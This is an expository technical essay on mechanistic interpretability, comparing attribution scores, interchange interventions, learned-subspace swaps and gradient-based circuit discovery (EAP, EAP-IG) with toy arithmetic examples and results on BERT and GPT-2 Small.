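Even an exact score for a hidden unit is compatible with many different computations. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that adds four digits and is small enough to check by hand. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two digits, another holds the sum of the last two, and the output layer adds the two units. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), the units hold 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14.

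### Equal scores from different inputs

With a baseline of zero, the argument has four steps:

1. The output is the sum of the two units, so its gradient with respect to each of them is 1 everywhere on the path.
2. Both units rise from 0 to 7, so integrated gradients gives each of them a score of 7.
3. The units play different roles, because the network computes one from the first two digits and the other from the last two.
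4. Units with equal scores can therefore play different roles, so a unit's role does not follow from its score.

The arithmetic is correct, but one could dispute whether the two units have different roles. Geiger and colleagues define a unit's role by what the network combined to produce it as well as by what it does to the output. If only the effect on the output counted, the roles would be the same, because the output layer gives both units a weight of 1. What went into each unit matters to anyone who wants to predict how the network responds to a change. Raising the first digit changes only one of the units, and resetting the other would not undo the effect.

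They add that they "are not implying that this is a flaw with integrated gradients". The limitation applies to any method that gives a representation a single number. Gradient times input would also give both units a score of 7, and setting either unit to zero would lower the output by 7.

The tie is a coincidence of this input and only makes the missing information easier to see. For (3, 4, 5, 1), the scores are 7 and 6, but you still can't tell from them which digits went into which unit.

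### Equal scores, different uses

The two units in the four-digit network get their values from different sources, but the network then uses them in the same way. The reverse can also happen. In a second example, which is not from the paper, two hidden units both have the value 2 and the baseline is zero. Three networks combine these units differently, but all three output 2.

| Output | Score of each unit | Drop when h₁ goes from 2 to 0 and h₂ stays at 2 | Rise when h₁ goes from 0 to 2 and h₂ stays at 0 |
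|---|---|---|---|
| min(h₁ + h₂, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ × h₂/2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first network either unit is enough, in the second each unit adds its own share, and in the third both are needed. For the minimum, the slope for h₁ is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. For the average it is always 0.5, and for the product it rises steadily from 0 to 1. In all three networks the slope averages 0.5, so multiplying that average by the displacement of 2 gives h₁ a score of 1.

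A different attribution method may not help. In each function, swapping the two units never changes the output, so the symmetry axiom requires equal scores, and completeness requires them to add up to 2. Any method that satisfies both axioms, including baseline Shapley, must therefore give each unit a score of 1.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar combinations in language models. It studies circuits, small parts of a network that account for one behaviour, and describes their connections as OR, ADDER and AND gates, which correspond to the three rows of the table. An OR gate typically joins backup paths for the same function, while an AND gate often joins paths for different functions that are all needed.

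Chen and colleagues tell the gates apart by intervening in two directions. Noising starts from a run on the original text and replaces activations with ones from an altered text. Denoising starts from the altered text and restores the original activations. The last two columns of the table show simple versions of these interventions, with zero as the altered value. Noising can miss part of an OR gate, because the remaining path still produces the output. Denoising can miss part of an AND gate, because restoring one path has no effect while the other is still missing. A connection found only by noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. This rule misclassifies some ADDER connections if one search is stricter than the other.

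Chen and colleagues also argue that estimates from a single gradient completely miss OR gates under noising and AND gates under denoising. The table's functions show both failures, since the slope of the minimum is 0 at (2, 2) and the slope of the product is 0 at (0, 0). Integrated gradients avoids them by averaging the gradient over the whole path between those points, but this averaging also gives all three functions the same score.

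### Scoring each unit by its inputs

In the four-digit example, integrated gradients can show where each unit's 7 came from by treating the hidden unit as the output to explain. The digits then score (3, 4, 0, 0) for one unit and (0, 0, 5, 2) for the other, so no digit has a nonzero score for both. Conductance gives a similar breakdown if a researcher keeps the terms for individual inputs separate.

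This is a good reply, but the original point still holds, since each unit now has four numbers instead of one. In a larger network, a layer with 1,000 units and an image with 10,000 pixels would give ten million scores to interpret for that one image.

The longer list can still mislead. Suppose a unit holds min(x₁ + x₂, 7), the sum of the first two digits capped at 7. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), its value is also 7 and its scores are also (3, 4, 0, 0). Someone who looked only at this input would conclude that the unit holds the sum of the first two digits. For (5, 4, 5, 2), that sum is 9, but the unit still holds 7.

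### Scoring many inputs

Testing more inputs would reveal the capped unit and distinguish the three functions in the table. If the hidden values are 2 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, the units score 1.33 and 0.67 for the minimum, 1 and 0.5 for the average, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the product.

This reply is largely right in principle. Because of completeness, someone with the scores for every possible set of hidden values, along with the output at the baseline, could reconstruct the whole function from the layer to the output. But a list of the outputs would work just as well, and with either list, which would be very long, the researcher would still have to work out that the network was, say, adding two numbers. Averaging the scores over a dataset shortens the list but again leaves only one number per unit.

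Geiger and colleagues also compared scores across many examples in a trained network, a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose pairs of sentences that differed at exactly one position. If one sentence has "sleepy" where the other has "hungry", the difference can decide the label, so the representations above those words should be especially important. First-layer scores did tend to be higher at the differing position than at a randomly chosen position where the sentences matched.

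The result shows that the scores identify a position that matters, but not what the network represents there. The network could represent the two words separately, or the logical relation between them, which is a step towards the answer. Either would make the position important. Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to identify which positions represented such relations, and those positions generally had high attribution scores too.

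### Scoring pairs

Another reply is to score pairs of units as well as single ones. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced a method for this called Integrated Hessians. The score that integrated gradients gives to feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to that score and ask how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the result is

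Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivative in this formula is how fast the slope for one feature changes as the other feature moves. If the features' effects simply add, the slope does not change and the interaction score is zero. The interaction scores for feature i, plus a remainder called its main effect, add up to its ordinary score, so the total over all features is still F(x) − F(x′).

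For the product h₁ × h₂/2, the ordinary score of h₁ is half the output, or h₁ × h₂/4. Applying the method again splits that score equally between the units, so the interaction score at (2, 2) is 0.5. For the average it is 0. For the minimum, the score of h₁ depends only on h₁ until the sum passes 2, after which it is 2h₁/(h₁ + h₂). This falls as h₂ rises, and the interaction score is −½ ln 2, or about −0.35. The interaction scores therefore distinguish the three functions. A positive score means that the units reinforce each other, and a negative score means that they partly duplicate each other.

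The main effects are harder to interpret. For the product, each unit's main effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though neither unit produces any output without the other.

Janizek and colleagues use the exclusive-or function to show why interactions matter. Its output is high if exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With both features off as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each feature the same score when both are on as when both are off. For a simple formula for the function, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, that score is 0. The interaction score when both are on is −0.5, which shows that the features cancel each other out instead of having no effect.

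They also applied the method to the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", even though "bad" is a negative word. The simpler network mostly had negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Scores for individual words would show that the networks weighed the words differently, but the pair scores suggest that this is because only DistilBERT had learned how negation works.

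Janizek and colleagues tested the method against known interactions by generating data in which the label was a weighted sum of functions of two features. They report that Integrated Hessians found the strongest pairs faster than competing methods, although they note in a figure caption that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which takes far longer to compute, was an exception. The test was favourable to the method in one respect, because the data contained no interactions among three or more features.

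A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so interaction scores calculated directly from them would all be zero. This would happen even for min(h₁ + h₂, 2), where the whole interaction comes from the corner at h₁ + h₂ = 2. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, log(1 + exp(kx))/k, before computing the scores, so the scores describe a slightly different network from the one in use. A large k keeps the curve close to the original ReLU but requires more integration steps.

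### What pair scores miss

Interaction scores do not help with the original four-digit example because its output is a sum, so every interaction is zero, both among the digits and between the two hidden units. Scoring each unit by its inputs solves that example but does not show how the network uses the units afterwards. A researcher who did not already know what was missing would have to compute both kinds of score.

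Integrated Hessians, which scores pairs of inputs, also satisfies implementation invariance, and Janizek and colleagues consider this an advantage. Because of this invariance, the pair scores give no more information about a network's internal steps than ordinary input scores do.

A single score per unit also leaves out how three or more units act in combination. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the effects of a network's components are not always additive, so a complete causal account would require intervening on every subset of them. For n components, that takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, or about a billion runs for thirty components. Their method avoids testing every subset by learning which components to keep to preserve a behaviour, but it still produces one number per component. They suggest training a model to produce separate scores for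 each example or task.

Even all 2ⁿ runs would not be enough if each component had only one replacement value. For example, h₁ × h₂/2 and (h₁ × h₂)²/8 both output 2 at (2, 2), give each unit a score of 1 and have an interaction score of 0.5. Setting either or both units to zero reduces both outputs to 0. The outputs differ only when a unit takes some other value. With h₁ at 1 and h₂ still at 2, the first function outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.5.

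### Amount, content and composition

In the four-digit network, the amount each unit contributes is 7. The content of one unit is the sum of the first two digits. Its composition is how the network computes that sum from the digits and then adds it to the other unit's value. The richer sets of scores described above recover some of the composition, such as which digits affect a unit and whether two units reinforce each other. None of them alone shows which variable a unit encodes, or that it encodes the same one for every input.

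Potts, a co-author of the paper that includes the four-digit network, reached a similar conclusion in *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 3* (2023), a recorded Stanford lecture. He said that attribution offers causal guarantees but only "okay characterizations of the representations", because it gives a degree of importance and the researcher has to guess why a representation is important. He made such a guess about a sentence in which "great" was part of what someone had said. A sentiment classifier's attribution scores were higher for "said" than for "great", and Potts suggested that the model had learned that the verb modifies the sentiment of the words it governs. This is a plausible claim about how the words combine, but the two scores would be unchanged if the model had merely learned that "said" often appears in texts with a certain label. An interaction score for the two words would be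 better evidence.

Scores are even harder to interpret when variables don't line up with individual units. Suppose a network computes two quantities, a and b, but stores them in two units as a + b and a − b. The output is the sum of the units, which is 2a, so b has no effect on it. If a is 3 and b is 1, the units hold 4 and 2, and with a zero baseline those are also their scores. Both units seem to matter, and the scores don't show that b is irrelevant. Rewriting the layer in terms of a and b gives scores of 6 and 0, but only someone who already suspects that the layer represents a and b would know to do this.

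*Causal Abstraction* notes that single neurons in trained networks often help represent several concepts, and concludes that individual activations are not sufficient as units of analysis. It recommends treating any proposed way of dividing up a representation as a hypothesis that experiments on the network could refute.

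## Interchange interventions and what they add

An interchange intervention can refute a hypothesis about what a hidden representation stands for. The researcher predicts how the output will change when a representation from one input replaces the corresponding one from another, then makes the swap and checks. *Causal Abstraction* points out that researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a network, because its weights and activations are available, but they lack a simpler description that is still accurate.

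### Predicting the result of a swap

Geiger and colleagues explain the procedure with a network that adds three digits, i, j and k:

1. State a causal model, which consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. Here the model first computes the partial sum i + j and then adds k.
2. Align each variable with a location in the network. The inputs and the output have obvious counterparts, but the researcher may have to try many hidden locations for the partial sum.
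3. Run the network on a base input, overwrite the chosen location with its activations from a source input, and compare the output with what the causal model gives after the same replacement.

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the network outputs 6 without a swap. The source's partial sum is 4 + 5 = 9, so the causal model predicts 9 + 3 = 12 after the swap. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis passes for this pair.

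One success is weak evidence, and this pair happens to be a poor one for telling hypotheses apart. Every digit in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing the sum of any two digits gives 12. A source such as (4, 0, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the location might hold | Predicted output, source (4, 5, 6) | Predicted output, source (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| i | 9 | 9 |
| i + j | 12 | 7 |
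| j + k | 12 | 10 |
| i + k | 12 | 15 |
| i + j + k | 15 | 13 |

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs. If the predictions hold for every pair, and also for swaps at the location aligned with k, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model produce the same output.

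The test rejects some representations that a probe would accept, such as the unit in the earlier digit network that encodes i + j but has no effect on the output. Swapping in its value from (4, 5, 6) raises the unit from 3 to 9 but leaves the output at 6 instead of raising it to the predicted 12.

Swaps can also distinguish units with equal scores. In the four-digit network, both units scored 7 on (3, 4, 5, 2), but replacing either unit's value with its value on (1, 1, 6, 3) changes the output, to 9 for one unit and 16 for the other.

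### What a successful swap supports

If all the swaps match, then for the tested inputs, the location encodes the partial sum and the network adds that sum to the third digit, whatever that digit is. Here, "encodes" means that inputs with the same partial sum are interchangeable at that location. A representation from (4, 5, 6) has the same effect as one from (2, 7, 0), because the first two digits add up to 9 in both. An attribution score of 9 for the location would support neither conclusion, since it gives only an amount for one input.

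However, the conclusions depend on the hypothesis. The location could consist of two units, one for i and one for j, with the network adding all three digits only at the output. Swapping both units would still give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the causal model's other predictions would hold too. The matching swaps therefore show that the partial sum is all that matters about this location, but not that the network has already done the addition there. Geiger and colleagues describe the first two digits as composed at the location, which is a slightly stronger claim than the swaps support. A finer hypothesis, that one of the two units carries i alone, could settle the question, because swapping only that unit would then give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

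The result also depends on the choice of inputs. For example, a unit that holds i + j capped at 7 passes every test in which the partial sums are 7 or less.

A swap can fail because the network doesn't compute the variable or because the researcher picked the wrong location. It can also fail because the network keeps a second copy of the variable elsewhere, which still has the base input's value after the swap.

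### The 2021 inference study

Geiger and colleagues tried the procedure on their BERT model for judging entailment and on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time in both directions. The sentence pairs came from a template with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

The correct labels had come from a symbolic algorithm that works up a tree, finding the logical relation first between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the sentences. That made the algorithm a natural causal model to test. On a test set designed to require generalisation, BERT was right 88.5% of the time and the BiLSTM 46.3%, although the BiLSTM had reached 99.4% on its training data. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the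 tree.

The researchers tested one variable of the tree at a time. One such variable is the relation between the object noun phrases. In an example base pair, the premise is "every baker eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis is "every baker eats some bread". The premise's phrase, "stale bread", is more specific, and the correct label is entailment. In the source pair, the premise has "book" and the hypothesis has "old book", so the hypothesis's phrase is more specific. Putting that relation into the base is like swapping "stale bread" and "bread", after which the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. The causal model therefore predicts that the label will change from entailment to neutral. To test this, the researchers copied BERT's vector for one token at one layer from the source into the base.

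For each model, they sampled 1,000 examples that it had labelled correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs of base and source for each variable and location. They did not expect every swap to succeed, so they looked for the largest subset of examples in which a swap between any two matched the causal model in both directions. The subset also had to include at least one swap for which the causal model predicted a new label.

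Geiger and colleagues found that, for almost every variable, the causal model held for BERT on a significant number of examples. For the BiLSTM, it held on much smaller subsets of examples. The best location in BERT for the object noun phrase relation was at the fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object.

This is good evidence that BERT's computation partly resembles the tree, but two details of the study weaken it. Requiring only one label-changing swap is lenient, because the causal model might predict no change for most of a subset's other pairs. The paper's separate success rates for label-changing swaps are a stricter measure. The researchers also selected each subset after seeing the results, so its size can't be used to predict which new examples will behave the same way.

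BERT was trained on full sentences and also on pairs of phrases labelled with their relations. Without these pairs, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. BERT was therefore trained directly to recognise the relation between two noun phrases, and the swaps add evidence that it used this relation when classifying full sentences.

The two-unit example above also applies here. The same swaps would succeed if the vector above the adjective held the four adjectives and nouns themselves and later layers worked out the relation from them. Each variable also had its own small causal model, with only that variable between input and output. So success for the noun phrase and the verb phrase separately does not guarantee that swapping both together would give the result the full tree predicts.

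### Where probes found the same information

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes on 12,800 examples to read the object noun phrase relation from BERT's representations. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few, as one would expect if BERT uses only some of the information in its representations.

A probe may do well because it has memorised its training examples. A standard control for this is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. Here the correction made no real difference. The phrases contained so many combinations of words that the control probes did little better than guessing, so the subtraction lowered all the scores by about the same amount. The control also cannot show whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

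### Effects of one component at a time

Researchers often make the same kind of swap without a causal model. They replace one component's activation, measure how much the output changes, and rank the components by the size of this effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that such effects can combine a component's own contribution and its interactions with the rest of the network.

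The interaction is the difference between the effects of noising and denoising. Suppose the output is a component's value times a value from the rest of the network. On the original text the two values are 3 and 2, and on an altered text they are both 1, so the outputs are 6 and 1. Noising puts the component's altered value into the original run, which lowers the output from 6 to 1 × 2 = 2, a drop of 4. Denoising puts its original value into the altered run, which raises the output from 1 to 3 × 1 = 3, a rise of 2. The noising effect of 4 is the sum of the pure effect of 2, which denoising measures, and an interaction of 2.

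Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task that others had studied in detail. Given a text such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The altered prompts contained no repeated name. The components were the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

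One head that copies the right name to the output had the largest denoising effect, 2.575. Its noising effect was only 0.294, because an interaction of −2.281 cancelled most of the denoising effect, and it ranked 12th by noising. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising. Restoring one such head has little effect when the rest of the model is processing a prompt without a repeated name.

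The effects of single heads also do not predict the effects of groups. An earlier study had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Replacing the activations of all 26 reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference between logits, by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit increased this preference when the circuit was intact but decreased it when the circuit's activations had been replaced.

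Interactions vanish if the effects of the component and of the rest of the network simply add up, and they tend to be small if the two texts are very similar. When the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For the names task in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interactions instead of trying to eliminate them, because their size and sign give clues about what a component does.

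This is a more serious problem for rankings than for tests of a causal model. A causal model predicts the output when one variable comes from the source and everything else from the base, so its prediction already includes any interaction between them. If the model multiplies two quantities, for example, it predicts the product of the source value of one and the base value of the other. Backup components are harder to handle, because they can make a swap fail at a location that the network normally uses.

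### Swapping along a learned direction

Replacing a whole vector is a crude intervention if the vector carries several variables. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other researchers developed after the 2021 study, looks for a direction or larger subspace within the vector and swaps only the part that lies in it. In the layer that stored a and b as a + b and a − b, swapping along the direction in which both units increase equally changes a without changing b. The method trains the direction, usually so that the output after each swap matches the causal model's prediction.

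Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the network does not use. Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. The output is therefore always x and comes entirely from the third unit.

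Suppose we swap from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction in which the first two units rise together. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the input itself. But the third unit is unchanged. The output changes because the swap carries the difference in the first unit over to the second, raising it to 2, a value it never takes in normal operation.

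Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, again on the task with the two names. They swapped activations between prompts that mentioned the names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. Swapping all the hidden units of one feed-forward module increased the preference by 8%, but swapping along a single learned direction within that module reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the module's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

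They do not conclude that swaps along learned directions are useless. They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Swapping the whole activation there had an effect of 123.6%, and swapping only along the learned direction had an effect of 140.7%. An effect above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Further experiments supported the view that the model really uses this direction.

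Researchers disagree about how to interpret the misleading cases. A module might contain two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel each other out, in which case the learned direction would be part of the real computation. Makelov and colleagues accept this as possible in principle but think it unlikely, because such pairs would have to exist in very many modules. They also concede that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit example, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues rejected the dormant-pathway explanation.

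Tanyel and Ayvaz ask why swapping a learned part of a representation so often has a larger effect than swapping the whole. They prove that if a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the three-unit example, swapping the third unit raises the output by 4, and so does swapping along the misleading direction. Swapping along a third direction, in which the first unit rises while the second falls, lowers the output by 4. The three effects add up to 4, the effect of swapping the whole vector.

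Training can favour parts with inflated effects. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, a small version of the Qwen model chose between "great" and "terrible" for a film review. The reference was a swap of the entire final state, which has the same effect as replacing the whole input. A direction trained with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, moved the answer three times as far as the reference did. Changing only the objective, to aim for the effect of replacing the whole input, brought the result close to the reference across fourteen models. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect is not in itself stronger evidence, and use the whole swap as the standard. By that standard, the extra 17 percentage points for the residual stream direction in GPT-2 Small do not strengthen the case for it.

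### When any model fits

Directions and flat subspaces are the simplest ways to divide up a representation. A researcher could also recode the representation with a nonlinear function, swap part of the code, and convert the result back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this function an alignment map. It proves that if the map is unrestricted, a network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task.

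The theorem also requires that the set of possible inputs be countable, that every layer preserve all the information about the input, and that every output be reachable from some state of each layer. The network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are roughly true of many real networks.

Roughly, if a layer preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can extract any variable from it. After a swap, the code may be a combination that no real input produces. The map can then convert each such combination into a layer state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the predictions come true because of the map.

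Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained nonlinear maps on language models from the Pythia family, using another version of the task with the names. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's performance on the task much more closely. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so linear maps are not completely reliable either.

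The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new data. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, even the nonlinear maps stayed at around 50% for one of the three algorithms tested. With the language models, the learned map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training sentences. Testing on new names or words is therefore a practical way to catch a map that has merely fitted its training examples. Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

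The swaps in the 2021 study avoid these particular problems because they copied whole vectors and used no learned map or direction. However, swapping a whole vector can't isolate one kind of information within it. If BERT's vector above the adjective carries information besides the noun phrase relation, a swap replaces that too, and the swap may fail because of this extra information even if the hypothesis about the relation is correct.

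## Gradient scores as estimates of interventions

Exact patching tests one place in a network at a time. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 Small, so testing them all takes 32,491 runs for each pair of texts. Larger models have more connections, and each run takes more compute. Researchers returned to gradients for studying internals because a single backward pass gives the slopes for every component, which is enough for a rough estimate of all the effects.

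### From a swap to a slope

Let a be a component's activation on the original text and a* its activation on an altered text. Write M(a) for the output of interest, such as the difference between two names' logits, when the component has activation a and the rest of the network runs on the original text. Patching measures M(a*) − M(a). If the output is roughly linear between the two activations, then

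M(a*) ≈ M(a) + (a* − a) × ∂M/∂a

and the effect of the patch is approximately

(a* − a) × ∂M/∂a

For a vector of activations, one multiplies entry by entry and sums the products. Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. For any number of components, it takes one forward pass on the altered text to record every a*, plus one forward and one backward pass on the original text. Apart from its sign, the formula is gradient times input with the altered text as the baseline.

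It therefore also fails on saturated functions. If later layers apply the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − h) to a component's activation h, which is 2 on the original text and 0 on the altered one, the estimate is 0, and a researcher who relied on it would discard a component that accounts for the whole output. Averaging the slope over the values between the two activations corrects this, as it does for input features.

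### Scoring connections

In a transformer, the input to each component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so every component has a connection, or edge, to every later one. Patching an edge from u to v replaces u's contribution to v's input and leaves u's contributions to other components unchanged. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of this patch by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input. EAP uses the same gradient for every edge into v.

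Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average and called the result edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the original and altered texts, and record the output of every component on each. The texts need the same number of tokens.
2. Choose m points on the straight line between the two texts' input embeddings.
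3. Run the network on each point and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every component's input. The loss is usually −M, so that a higher loss means worse performance.
4. Average the m gradients for each component.
5. Score each edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output, from original to altered text, by the average gradient at v.
6. Build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. Hanna and colleagues start at the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into a component already in the circuit.
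7. Run the network with every edge outside the circuit set to its value on the altered text, and measure what remains of the behaviour.

The last step gives the circuit's faithfulness:

(M for the circuit − M for the altered text) / (M for the full network − M for the altered text)

A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it does as well as the full network and 0 if it does no better than the full network does on the altered text. For example, GPT-2 Small scores the right name 3.80 higher than the wrong one on the two-name task, but only 0.03 higher on the altered prompts. A circuit that scores the right name 2.29 higher therefore has a faithfulness of about 0.6. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

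Averaging also lets EAP-IG use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some researchers use to measure a patch's effect. It measures how far the network's output probabilities move from their original values. On the original text, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. The gradient is generally not zero at the blended points that EAP-IG uses.

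### Why the scores need not add up

Unlike integrated gradients, EAP-IG doesn't satisfy completeness, even though it combines parts of two methods that do. It uses a component's total change, as layer integrated gradients does, but takes its gradients along the path the activations follow as the embeddings move, as conductance does.

The earlier network with one input x, hidden units h₁ = x and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and output h₁ × h₂ shows the difference. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises by 2. The gradient for h₁ is the value of h₂, which averages 0.25 over the real route, and h₁ changes by 2, so the size of its score is 0.5. The gradient for h₂ averages 1 and h₂ changes by 1, so its score is 1. The total is 1.5. (With several layers, the scores could not sum to the output difference in any case, because each layer passes on much the same effect and a sum over all of them would count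 it repeatedly.)

In this network, the single gradient predicts the effect of a patch better than the averaged gradient does. Resetting either unit to 0 lowers the output by 2, and the gradient at x = 2 predicts this exactly for both units because the output is linear in each unit when the other stays fixed. There is therefore no saturation for averaging to correct. Averaging also mixes in slopes from points where the other unit has a different value.

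### Results on GPT-2 Small

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "Mary" after "John gave a bottle of milk to" | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, while patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "she" after "The nurse said that" | EAP and EAP-IG trail patching up to 500 edges, but both pass 0.8 |
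| Greater-than | a year after 1741, to end a war that began then | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital to country | "Albania" after "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Verb agreement | "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG succeeds |
| Categories | "gems" after "diamonds, and other" | at 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP is about halfway |

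EAP-IG matched or beat the single gradient on every task, with the two largest gaps on verb agreement and categories. On verb agreement, EAP had scored one essential edge too low, the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward module. On the indirect object task, patching led only when the researchers scored edges by the difference in logits, not by KL divergence.

The category result is harder to interpret. The circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence did better than both circuits from exact patching, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that it may have scored so high by leaving out components that normally work against the right answer. Such a circuit would reproduce the behaviour without including every component that contributes to it.

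Five points on the path were enough, and three would probably have been enough, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 for input scores. Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original and altered texts often differ by only a word, so the path is much shorter than one from a black image to a photograph. Choosing edges also may not require an accurate integral. A cruder method that averages only the gradients at the two ends of the path did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement, so much of the benefit may come from just including a gradient at or near the altered text.

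### Better circuits without better estimates

EAP-IG may find better circuits because it estimates the effects of patches more accurately, but the evidence for this is mixed. On all six tasks, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real patching effects, always higher than EAP's. But its average error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the ranking from patching. Its 50 or so highest-scoring edges did generally include more of the edges with the largest measured effects than EAP's. Most of the 32,491 edges have little effect, so a method can rank them badly and still find a good circuit.

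Judging a circuit by how many components it shares with a known one can be just as misleading. Researchers had previously judged EAP by this overlap with circuits found by hand. But on the indirect object task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness of zero. On the greater-than task, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

These checks are possible because each score predicts something a researcher can measure, namely how patching one edge will change the output. A circuit implies the broader prediction that the behaviour will persist when all the other edges carry activations from the altered text. This broader prediction can fail even if every score is exact, because components interact, as described in the previous section.

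### The 2025 benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides a standard comparison of methods for finding circuits. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and covers the indirect object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It measures the faithfulness of each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two numbers.

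The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that perform the task better. A CPR of 2 means that, averaged over the sizes, the circuit favors the right answer about twice as strongly as the full network does. To build circuits for this measure, the benchmark picks edges with high positive scores. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave more like the full network, so the benchmark picks edges with large scores of either sign.

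*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports new entries from a competition on the same benchmark. The strongest on CPR was a hybrid that averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. The version of EAP-IG marked "activations" interpolates each layer's activations instead of the input embeddings, so it needs more runs in deeper models. The table shows the three combinations of model and task for which exact patching was also practical.

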